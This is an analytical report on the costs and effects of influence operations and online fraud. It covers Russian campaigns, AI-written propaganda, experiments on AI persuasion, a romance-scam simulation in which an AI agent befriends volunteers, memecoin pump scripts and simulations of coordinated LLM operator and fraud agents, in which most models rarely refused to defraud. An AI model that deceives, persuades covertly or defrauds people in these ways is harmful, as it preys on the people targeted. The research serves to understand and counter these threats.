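SDA's reports to its sponsor fit this account. Its head, Ilya Gambashidze, took notes on at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023, recording which articles had been "well received" by officials. The firm also prepared a digest of 15 foreign publications about Doppelganger, introduced with the claim that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". The digest included Meta's statement that this was "the largest and most aggressive covert influence operation from Russia since 2017", which Meta had published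 while announcing that it was removing the network. SDA was thus presenting its exposure as evidence of success, which would offset part of S for a contractor.

SDA also had goals beyond output. Laine and Morozova found documents that defined success as the far-right Alternative for Germany and France's National Rally each polling at 20%. But National Rally had already won 23% in the 2019 European election, and many things besides fake comments affect a party's support. After the 2024 European election, SDA credited its social media campaign with "a serious success". It also claimed to have created a meme mocking Ukraine's president that Elon Musk shared, according to records described by FinChannel. A sponsor had few ways to check either claim.

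The officials may have had realistic expectations. According to Gambashidze's notes, Sergei Kiriyenko, the senior official overseeing the project, called it "an impossible task" in July 2022, and SDA warned in its review of the European election that far-right gains would not necessarily help Russia. A government may also think it worthwhile to alarm its opponents, and would then count worried headlines among the results it paid for.

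### How far an operation spreads

Researchers outside an operation have a similar problem, because they rarely know its aims and can't see inside people's heads. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed measuring where the material travels instead. The scale has six categories:

| Category | Where the material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
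| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, with mainstream media amplifying it |
| 5 | To celebrities, politicians or other prominent people who amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

A thousand accounts that repeat each other's posts within one Facebook community remain in category 1 however much they write. A single post can reach category 5 if a celebrity shares it. Musk's sharing of the meme is an example, if SDA really made it. The Florida rallies would probably place the Internet Research Agency in category 6, since real people acted on its posts. Spread depends partly on journalists and politicians whom the organiser doesn't control, so more output doesn't reliably raise the category.

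The scale doesn't measure persuasion. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points to its limits for campaigns that can succeed without wide exposure. A campaign that privately wins over 20 legislators might never rise above category 1.

Follower counts are another common measure, and they bear little relation to spending. Meta published both for several networks that it removed in the first half of 2026:

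| Origin and main target | Advertising | Page followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | $27,600 | 64,600 | – |
| France and Spain: France and French-speaking Africa | $21,400 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
| Russia: France, through an invented think tank | $6,400 | 200 | 200 |
| Russia: Hungary | $1,400 | 15,200 | – |
| Israel: several countries, for hire | $100 | 32,500 | 248,000 |

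The invented think tank spent about $16 per follower on advertising, while the network in France and Spain spent 11 cents. Neither figure includes wages. Some of the followers may have been fake, particularly those of the Israeli operation, which ran clusters of accounts to make its main accounts look popular.

### Did the 2016 operation change votes?

New Knowledge's *The Disinformation Report* (2018) says the Internet Research Agency reached 126 million people on Facebook and more than 20 million on Instagram, and posted 10.4 million tweets. If the US project cost $1.9 million a year, three years of it would have cost less than five cents per Facebook user reached. But a person counts as reached if a post merely appeared in their feed.

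The best evidence on the effects of exposure comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users repeatedly during 2016 and counted how many of the posts that could have appeared in each person's feed came from accounts Twitter had identified as part of the Russian campaign. They then compared changes in views and votes between people with more exposure and people with less.

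One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts. Exposure was also concentrated among people who identified strongly as Republicans, most of whom needed little persuading to vote for Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from these accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

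This result covers one platform and one election. The agency had much larger audiences on Facebook and Instagram, where it ran groups and advertised rallies, and effects there could have been different. The study also estimates average effects. In a sample of 1,500, the most exposed 1% are about 15 people, far too few to show whether heavy exposure changes some minds. A shift too small for the survey to detect could still matter in a close election. Exposure to the posts also wasn't random, so other differences between respondents could have hidden an effect.

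These objections mean that small or local effects are possible, but they are not evidence of a large effect, which is unlikely on Twitter given the amount of competing political material. If the sponsor was paying for votes, the available evidence suggests it got poor value for money. More posts of the same kind would mostly have reached the same small group of committed partisans.

### Doppelganger divides

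Doppelganger pursued volume for several years. By late 2024, according to Meta, its activity on Facebook and Instagram was mainly advertisements with a few words over a picture, aimed at Germany, France and Israel. The ads had no links to other websites and built no following, and Meta called them "memes to nowhere". Meta says its automated systems usually blocked them before anyone saw them.

In late January 2026 this activity stopped for more than a month. It resumed in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, which had an election coming. By late May it had returned to France and Germany but dropped Israel. Meanwhile SDA and ANO Dialog, a state-linked Russian organisation that had worked on Doppelganger from early on, were setting up smaller campaigns with distinct methods:

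- SDA created news brands aimed at the European Union and Ukraine, with 21 accounts and pages and about 1,300 followers.
- ANO Dialog promoted a party in Armenia's June 2026 election, partly by addressing Armenians living in Germany, France and the United States. This campaign had 51 accounts and pages and up to 20,000 followers.
- ANO Dialog and a Russian public relations firm ran opinion polls with leading questions in Moldova and elsewhere, then advertised the results as if they were neutral statistics. This campaign had 144 accounts, pages and groups and up to 8,900 followers.

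Together the three had at most about 30,200 followers, an average of 140 for each account, page or group that Meta removed. Meta attributes the change to its enforcement, which it believes forces the operators to keep adapting and lowers the quality of their work. This explanation is plausible for a campaign whose advertisements almost never got through, though Meta has an interest in the conclusion.

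The sponsor's wishes may also have played a part. The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* translates a leaked SDA planning file for campaigns in Europe and Armenia, and RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes leaked reports on many other projects at various stages. A contractor that sells projects has reason to propose new ones whether or not a platform is blocking its old ones.

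Smaller campaigns need more organising for each post. The same picture and slogan can go to a whole country, but a fake persona aimed at an Armenian living in Berlin has to pass as an acquaintance who knows both places, and a fake polling institute needs questionnaires, results and a website. Every campaign also needs someone to follow local news and keep its accounts separate from those of other campaigns. If people do this work, splitting an operation into smaller campaigns makes M and O a larger share of its cost. The audiences so far have been small.

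## What changes when AI writes the messages and holds the conversations

Software that writes the messages and holds the conversations could help an organiser in three ways. It could make messages cheaper, which lowers M, and more convincing, which raises the share of people who act. It could also let one operator hold many more long conversations, which would make it worth approaching people whom campaigns used to ignore.

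### What a post costs

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) modelled what propagandists pay for short social media posts. Job advertisements and press reports, mostly about the Internet Research Agency, suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Averaged over those ranges, a human-written post costs $0.44.

Developers charge for language models by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Musser allowed 40 tokens for a post and estimated that a draft cost between $0.0006 and $0.024 at 2023 prices. A campaign that posted every draft unread would therefore save about 98% of its writing costs. But Musser expected most campaigns to have a person approve each draft, which leads to this formula:

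**cost per usable post = (w / αL + c) / u**

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α is how many times faster that person can review a draft than write a post, c is the price of a draft, and u is the share of drafts good enough to use. Dividing by u spreads the cost of rejected drafts over the drafts the campaign posts.

Suppose a worker earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, so each post costs 40 cents. If AI writes the drafts and the worker reviews them five times as fast as he writes posts, each review costs 8 cents. If generating a draft costs another cent, each reviewed draft costs 9 cents, and if three-quarters of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 12 cents. AI saves the employer money as long as more than 22.5% of drafts are usable (9 cents divided by 40 cents).

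Nobody had measured α for propagandists, so Musser used a range of 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers working with AI. On average across all the ranges, AI starts to save money when 25% of drafts are usable, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%. When 75% are usable, it cuts the cost of writing by 67%, or about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts.

### The same model with free AI

Model prices have changed since 2023, but they can't fall below zero, so a free model gives the most that cheaper AI could save at late-2026 prices. Setting c to zero and keeping Musser's other ranges lowers the break-even share from 25% to 20%. It raises the saving at 75% usable from 67% to 73%. All the remaining cost is the wage of the person who reads the drafts, so the saving depends much more on how fast that person works:

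| Reviewing speed, compared with writing | Break-even share of usable drafts | Saving if 75% are usable | Saving if all are usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 6 times as fast | 17% | 78% | 83% |
| 10 times as fast | 10% | 87% | 90% |

More reliable models also help, but earlier models left limited room for improvement. Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote 18 propaganda articles and only two missed the point. To save nearly all of its writing costs, a campaign has to stop reviewing the output, and it then risks publishing the model's mistakes.

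The price of the model matters for longer work. An agent that reads a thread before replying might use 4,000 tokens instead of 40. At the GPT-4 price Musser used, that reply would cost 24 cents, more than half the cost of a human-written post.

For a large operation, the savings on posts are modest. At 44 cents each, the 400 comments that the Social Design Agency planned for one project in Germany and France would have cost $176 to write. The Internet Research Agency posted about 10 million tweets over several years, and AI might have saved it about $3 million in total on writing them. By comparison, Project Lakhta spent about $12 million in 2016 alone. Small firms that sell manipulation campaigns may benefit more. In Axios's *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at Alethea, which detects disinformation, said AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many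 more firms to sell disinformation services.

Developers can push costs back up by banning propagandists from their models. Musser assumed that each ban takes up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. If the only alternative is writing by hand, AI stops being worth using once the developer has about a 4% chance of catching misuse on each output. Open-weight models weaken this deterrent because propagandists can switch to them. If 70% of an open-weight model's drafts are usable, compared with 75% of the monitored model's, bans can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts before switching becomes cheaper.

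### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. At first its operators copied articles from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, often changing only the name of the source. From about 20 September 2023, they had an OpenAI model rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. They evidently didn't read everything they published, because some articles still contained the model's notes about the slant it had been told to adopt.

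After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period and covered a wider range of topics. The model could translate Russian articles and give mainstream American ones a cynical tone. Some of the leaked notes included importance scores for articles, which suggests the operators also used AI to choose what to publish.

The researchers tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period in a survey of 880 American adults. Reading an article from either period made people more likely to agree with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents found the site equally credible in both periods.

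DC Weekly had already been copying articles at almost no cost, so AI did not replace writers there. AI gave the operators more text, with the slant they wanted, that a search for copied sentences would not find. Wack and colleagues had no figures for the site's costs and could not rule out that something else changed at the same time.

The extra articles also seem to have been mainly a backdrop for a few false stories. The site published 22,889 articles between April and November 2023, but the operation used it to spread little more than a dozen carefully invented stories. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress repeated one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts.

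### How far a chatbot moves people

A chatbot can answer objections, which an article can't. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, in which 19 language models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten messages, which lasted nine minutes on average. Agreement was 9.4 points higher in the average condition than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

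The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the difference:

- Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.
- Training a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies added 2.3 points for open-weight models. This made a small one about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of the time.
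- Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- Tailoring the argument to the participant added only 0.4 points.

An organiser therefore doesn't need the largest model and would gain little from profiling each target. The best combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

The persuasive models made many checkable claims, and were less accurate. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. An organiser who doesn't care about accuracy could accept them, but would gain no particular advantage from lying.

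Much of the persuasive effect doesn't require a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also had people read a 200-word message written by AI, which moved their views by 6.1 or 6.9 points depending on the model. Conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

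Voters are harder to persuade about candidates they already know. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans each chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Three rounds of messages shifted support by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the shift remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect exceeded 10 points. Probably fewer people had made up their minds about psychedelics than about Trump.

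### AI against skilled persuaders

These experiments compared AI with no message or a written one, but an organiser choosing between AI and staff needs to know how AI compares with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants discussed a British policy issue by text with either an AI or a person, without being told which.

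| Persuader | Number | Basic hourly pay | Increase in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | £12 | 4.7 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 points |
| AI | 6 models | – | about 13 points |

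The debaters included four world champions and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. No individual human persuader did reliably better than the AI.

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

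In a covert campaign, an account that poses as a retired teacher but answers in a second with 300 words of statistics will not pass as one for long. An organiser who hides the AI behind a human persona therefore has to give up much of its advantage over experts. The slowed-down AI was still about twice as persuasive as an ordinary member of the public, who is probably a fairer comparison than an expert for a commentator working to a daily quota.

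The effects also fade. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An organiser trying to influence an election would need to reach people shortly before the vote or keep talking to them. Fading doesn't matter to a pump group, which needs members to stay convinced for only a few minutes.

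R depends on people acting, and a change in their opinions is a poor predictor of whether they will. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments with 14,779 people, that AI increased the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the paper found no correlation between AI's effect on people's attitudes and its effect on their behaviour.

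The contest with skilled persuaders also measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Giving away part of a bonus is a much smaller step than moving savings into an unknown token, so the result is weak evidence of how many people would buy one.

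### Getting people to listen

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part for pay. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), they had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, whereas a social media user can scroll past in less than a second. In the US election experiment, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

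In these experiments, paying for participants' attention cost much more than generating the text. Participants in the contest between AI and skilled persuaders earned about £12 an hour, or about £2.80 for a typical 14-minute conversation. The AI's replies in such a conversation total about 1,800 words, which would have cost roughly 14 cents to generate at GPT-4's 2023 price, excluding the charge for input text.

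Suppose, using invented response rates, that one in 1,000 people shown a campaign's post stays for a conversation that moves them by 10 points. The average shift across the whole audience is 0.01 points. If one in 100 instead reads a short message that moves them by 6 points, the average shift is 0.06 points. A modest difference in how many people pay attention can easily outweigh the larger effect a conversation has on each person. When the Internet Research Agency advertised its Florida rallies, about 14% of the people the ads reached clicked on them, but they were clicking on a local event and had not agreed to a debate.

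People's suspicion of bias may reduce the effect further. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT argued with people about economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues write that labelling a message as AI-written has not been found to make it less persuasive. If both results hold outside experiments, an organiser has more reason to hide who sponsors the campaign than to hide its use of AI.

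### Who is worth a conversation

Long conversations used to take so much labor that fraudsters tried to limit how many they had. Herley (2012), in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, explains why fraudsters send emails about West African fortunes that most people find ridiculous. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long exchange that someone has to handle personally. People who reply but never pay are false positives, and the time spent on them can use up all the profit. An absurd opening puts off almost everyone except the most gullible, so the fraudster spends time only on the people most likely to pay.

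An example with invented figures shows what happens when the follow-up becomes cheap. Suppose 10,000 people would answer a believable opening message. Of these, 100 are very trusting and have a 10% chance of paying, 900 are fairly trusting and have a 1% chance, and 9,000 are sceptical and have a 0.1% chance. Anyone who pays loses $2,000. A full conversation costs $100 if a person conducts it and $5 if AI does.

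| Opening | People who reply | Expected victims | Take | Profit with human follow-up | Profit with AI follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 100 | 10 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $19,500 |
| Slightly odd | 1,000 | 19 | $38,000 | −$62,000 | $33,000 |
| Believable | 10,000 | 28 | $56,000 | −$944,000 | $6,000 |

When humans handle the follow-up, only the absurd opening message is profitable. When AI handles it, the slightly odd message is the most profitable, and the fraudster pursues 1,000 people instead of 100. The number of victims rises only from 10 to 19, because the 900 new targets are much less likely to pay. Profit rises by $23,000, of which $9,500 comes from cheaper conversations with the original 100 people and $13,500 from the new targets. Screening out sceptics is still worthwhile, because even at $5 a conversation they cost more than they bring in.

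The same calculation may explain why pump groups broadcast to a channel instead of talking to members one by one. Investors who lost money in the honeypot operations described earlier lost an average of $111 each. If one in 20 people approached could be talked into buying, a conversation would have to cost less than $5.55 to pay for itself. Few human conversations long enough to be useful cost that little, but an AI conversation could. The nearest equivalent in influence operations is the Internet Research Agency's correspondence with American activists, which took specialists' time and reached few people but led to actual rallies.

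### AI and human operators in a simulated romance scam

Romance-baiting scams are the closest thing to an established industry of long manipulative conversations. Criminal groups, many of them in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, have workers spend weeks befriending strangers online and then steer them to fake cryptocurrency platforms. Many of the workers are trafficking victims. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact or built trust, mostly by following scripts. These staff asked early about a target's job, family and investments and dropped anyone who seemed poor, doubtful or slow to reply, as Herley's argument predicts.

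To see whether AI could do this work, the researchers had volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent. It wrote short messages, made small typing errors, waited before replying and kept summaries of earlier days. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, about ten (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. They also reported trusting the AI more.

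One volunteer described the agent as "a very good listener", and participants sent it most of their messages. It can't have won by giving people a large number of facts, as the chatbots in the political experiments did, so patience and constant attention may be an advantage that AI keeps even when it writes at human speed.

With so few participants, though, the size of the difference is uncertain. The human partners were university recruits with six hours' training, not experienced fraudsters, and the human and AI partners recommended different kinds of app. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending someone money.

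The scam groups had only partly adopted AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they or their colleagues used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish and draft messages. Some groups were testing whether one worker could use it to chat with several targets at once, but Gressel and colleagues heard of none that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. This fits the earlier calculation for long texts, since an agent in a weeks-long conversation has to process its instructions and part of the history again for each reply. AI would become cheaper than human labour sooner for an organiser who pays normal wages.

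Insiders also agreed that senior staff still handled persuading the victim to hand over money. This step takes little time compared with the weeks of chat before it, so automating it would save little, and a mistake can waste all that earlier work.

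## What changes when software coordinates the accounts and the trades

O is the organiser's cost of assigning roles, timing actions and tracking results. Simple scripts already do much of this work in the market for memecoins, crypto tokens with no business behind them. One person can use scripts to create a token, buy it through dozens of accounts, trade it back and forth and fill its page with praise. Researchers can measure the results because every trade is public. An AI agent could also change the plan as it goes, but most of the evidence on that comes from simulations.

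### How a launch platform sets prices

Pump.fun, the largest launch platform on the Solana blockchain, lets anyone create a token in seconds without an identity check. Traders buy from and sell to a program that sets the price by a formula, so an organiser can sell without finding a buyer.

Ding, Luo and Xu, in *Decompose Market Manipulation Strategies*, set out the formula. Each token has a supply of 1 billion, of which the program offers 793.1 million for sale. The program starts as if it held 30 SOL (Solana's currency) and 1,073 million tokens, and it keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Once buyers have paid in x SOL, the price is:

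**price = (x + 30)² / k**

Here k is 30 × 1,073 million, or about 32.2 billion. When x reaches 85, the token moves to an ordinary decentralised exchange. The price is then (115 / 30)², or about 14.7, times its starting price.

Suppose a token's creator spends 5 SOL before anyone else and gets 153 million tokens. Other traders then spend 30 SOL, the last 5 of which buy only 41 million tokens. If the creator then sells everything, the program pays out 15.4 SOL, a profit of 10.4 SOL before the platform's 1% fee on each trade. That leaves 19.6 SOL in the program for the traders who paid in 30, so their combined loss equals the creator's gain.

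An organiser can therefore profit by buying early and by attracting people who buy later.

### What the scripts are for

Ding and colleagues studied 6,000 pump.fun tokens, half from before and half from after the launch of Donald Trump's own token on 17 January 2025, and weighted them to represent the whole platform. They looked for four kinds of script:

| Script | Purpose | Share of tokens | Creator's average profit without it | Creator's average profit with it |
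|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden purchases by the creator | To buy first while making one person's stake look like demand from several | 24% | $104 | $265 |
| Sniping by outsiders | To buy within about two seconds of the launch, ahead of ordinary traders | 84% | $187 | $132 |
| Fake trades | To make the token look busy | 4% | $124 | $556 |
| Fake comments | To make the token look popular | 26% | $132 | $138 |

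The profit figures don't account for the cost of the scripts. Fake trades were associated with by far the largest gain, and fake comments with a gain of only $6. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the platform's design. Every trade moves a token to the top of the front page, but traders see the comments only after opening the token's own page. The comments were mostly short slogans, and a language model could write better ones, but comment scripts seem to earn the least.

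These figures imply that creators made an average of about $142 per launch across all the tokens. Dhawan and Putniņš estimated $17,000 per pump for the Telegram groups of 2017 and 2018. Cheap coordination probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it, because those groups operated in a different market. Anyone can now launch a token, and outsiders with faster scripts compete with the creator to buy early. Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, recorded 200,443 launches in 88 hours in late September 2026, or about 38 a minute. Of the tokens with complete records, 53% never held more than 1 SOL of buyers' money.

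According to Ding and colleagues, organisers can buy or rent the scripts through Telegram instead of writing them. Gafarov also describes *Meme Coin Factories* (Szwajcok, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that found a market for manipulation tools on pump.fun. It sorted the manipulation into five types: wash trading, hiding the creator's addresses, coordinated selling, copycat coins and manipulation of social media. For this kind of campaign, much of O is now the price of a tool.

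Some of the traders these campaigns target are also software. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) reports that the documentation for several trading bots lists a token's reply and holder counts among the signals for buying. An organiser who fakes those counts can therefore trigger purchases without persuading anyone. The token's listing also doesn't show whether its creator has launched hundreds of others.

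Some traders also use services that automatically copy another wallet's trades. An organiser can build a profitable-looking record with one wallet and then sell to the people who copy it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading*, tested a defence in which three language-model agents assess the wallet, the token and the timing before copying a trade. In a test on past data, people who followed its choices would have made 3% per token on average, while the other methods would have lost them money. AI agents may therefore also make some targets harder to fool.

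### Do the scripts cause the gains?

Luo and colleagues found that tokens with fake trades or fake comments reached higher peaks and collapsed more slowly than other tokens. Hidden purchases and sniping had little effect on the peak or the speed of collapse, which suggests that they mainly shift profit from slower traders to faster ones. Luo and Xu also worked on the study by Ding and colleagues, and both papers appear to use the same 6,000 tokens, so they don't provide independent evidence.

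Fake comments may attract buyers, but organisers may also spend more effort on tokens that are already rising. The test for fake comments is also more likely to flag popular tokens. Ding and colleagues counted a token as having a comment script if a language model classified even one of its comments as automated, so a token with 500 comments has many more chances to be flagged by mistake than a token with three.

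To better isolate the effect of fake activity, Ding and colleagues compared the number of traders minute by minute in the half hour before and after the first fake trade or comment. Their control group was tokens of the same age with no such activity. The number of traders rose by about 98% after fake trades began and about 116% after fake comments began.

This comparison removes lasting differences between tokens, such as a better name or picture. But the same pattern would appear if an organiser started a script just as interest picked up, or if a crowd of arriving traders posted the first comments. Ding and colleagues treat the increases as causal. Their estimates are the best available, but they are probably too high, particularly for comments. If fake comments doubled the number of traders, they would probably add more than $6 to the creator's profit.

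Gafarov faced a similar problem when studying groups of wallets. He searched for wallets that repeatedly bought the same tokens early, shared a source of money or sent each other funds, and found 23,710 groups. Their members bought earlier and took out more money than similarly active wallets, while late buyers lost money. Tokens with such groups rose and fell in price as they would in a pump, but the difference from other tokens disappeared when he compared them only with similar ones. The groups may therefore be good at choosing tokens that would have risen anyway. In his simulations, an outsider who bought at the first sign of a group lost money in all 32 versions of the test.

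*A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025) followed memecoins on four blockchains for three months. Of the 707 that more than doubled in price, 82.6% showed signs of artificial growth, such as wash trading. This figure covers only tokens that rose, so it doesn't show how often the same tactics failed.

The evidence that coordinated wallets take money from slower buyers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they create the demand.

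### Agents that know their teammates

A script repeats its instructions whether or not they are working. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could work out their own tactics. It simulated a small version of X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Ten were operators assigned to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts.

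In the first condition, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also held a private discussion every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, which a separate agent merged into a ranked list. The researchers ran each condition three times, for 50 rounds each.

| Average result | Goal only | Teammates' names | Joint planning |
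|---|---|---|---|
| Density of links among operators (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Diversity of the operators' audience (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates is nearly as effective as planning together. This holds for the links among operators, where planning added nothing, but less well for the effect on everyone else. Knowing teammates produced about 60% of the total gain in re-shares by ordinary users and about 40% of the gain in posts with the hashtag. The hashtag figure varied so much between runs in the first condition that the differences in it could be due to chance.

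The coordination may have been less spontaneous than it sounds. Orlando and colleagues write that the operators received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but they say in the appendix that the second condition added "explicit instructions for coordination" to the agents' basic task. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the agents to cooperate, not just from telling them who their teammates were.

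For an organiser, the result still suggests that ten accounts might need very little supervision. The simulation doesn't show whether they would win over real people, because its ordinary users ran on the same model as the operators. Operators also made up one in five accounts, a far larger presence than the Russian accounts had in the average American Twitter user's feed in 2016. Even in the simulation, better coordination brought more re-shares but did not make the audience more diverse.

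### Fraud in a simulated crowd

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated financial fraud on a social network with ten malicious agents and 100 ordinary users. The malicious agents could post in public, win a user's trust in private messages and then ask for money. They worked from posts covering 28 kinds of scam, including fake investments, jobs and charities. The researchers tried different models for the malicious agents but always used the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-32B for the users.

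| Model running the malicious agents | Private conversations that ended in fraud | Users defrauded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.2% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% | 17% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning mode off) | 76.5% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 11.1% | 4% |

The table shows that DeepSeek-R1 was slightly less successful than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in private conversations but defrauded more than twice as many users. Ren and colleagues attribute the higher number of victims to the agents' public activity, which included promoting the scams and using accomplices to make them more visible. Letting malicious agents share information privately also increased fraud. An organiser who already has a persuasive model may therefore gain more from improving coordination than from making the model more persuasive.

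Longer contact also raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate in private conversations, from 10.8% with five rounds of interaction to 60.2% with 40. When the researchers added warnings to private chats, agents running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded users more often than they did without the warnings. Hardly any of the models refused to take part. Only the largest Llama model often chose to do nothing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most cautious of the others, refused 0.3% of the time.

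We can't use these percentages to predict how many people would fall for such a scheme. A model playing a user has no savings to lose, and it may accept a stranger's story more readily than a person would. Even in a real pump group, whose members joined to buy, very few may trade, as in the BVB pump. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models. More capable models generally defrauded more users. All the models in the table are more than a year old, so newer ones would probably do better at fraud unless their developers have trained them to refuse.

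### Ten thousand simulated citizens

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated influence operations on a much larger scale. Its main tests had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operators, all running on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. A manager agent gave the operators private guidance as the campaign moved through ten phases, from studying the audience to spreading the message and adapting it. The researchers ran each campaign's simulation 13 times with the operators and 13 times without them.

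All the campaigns moved opinion, measured on a scale from 0 to 10, in the intended direction. Support for eating insects rose by 0.13 points more than it did without the operators, and trust in Russia also rose by 0.13. In a separate set of runs, trust in public institutions fell by 0.34.

These shifts depend on a rule that the researchers wrote. When a civilian sees a relevant post, a language model judges how persuasive it is, and the program then changes the civilian's opinion by this amount:

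**change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence**

Personal weight is how easily that civilian changes their mind, repetition reduces the effect of seeing the same post again, and confidence is how sure the judging model is. The update rate scales every change, and it isn't based on measurements of real people. Doubling it would roughly double the results. Olejnik and colleagues write that the simulation does not estimate real-world persuasion.

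It does show that software can coordinate a very large campaign. In a further run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, software passed on the guidance, recorded the results and decided when to start the next phase. Managers at the Internet Research Agency did this kind of work by hand.

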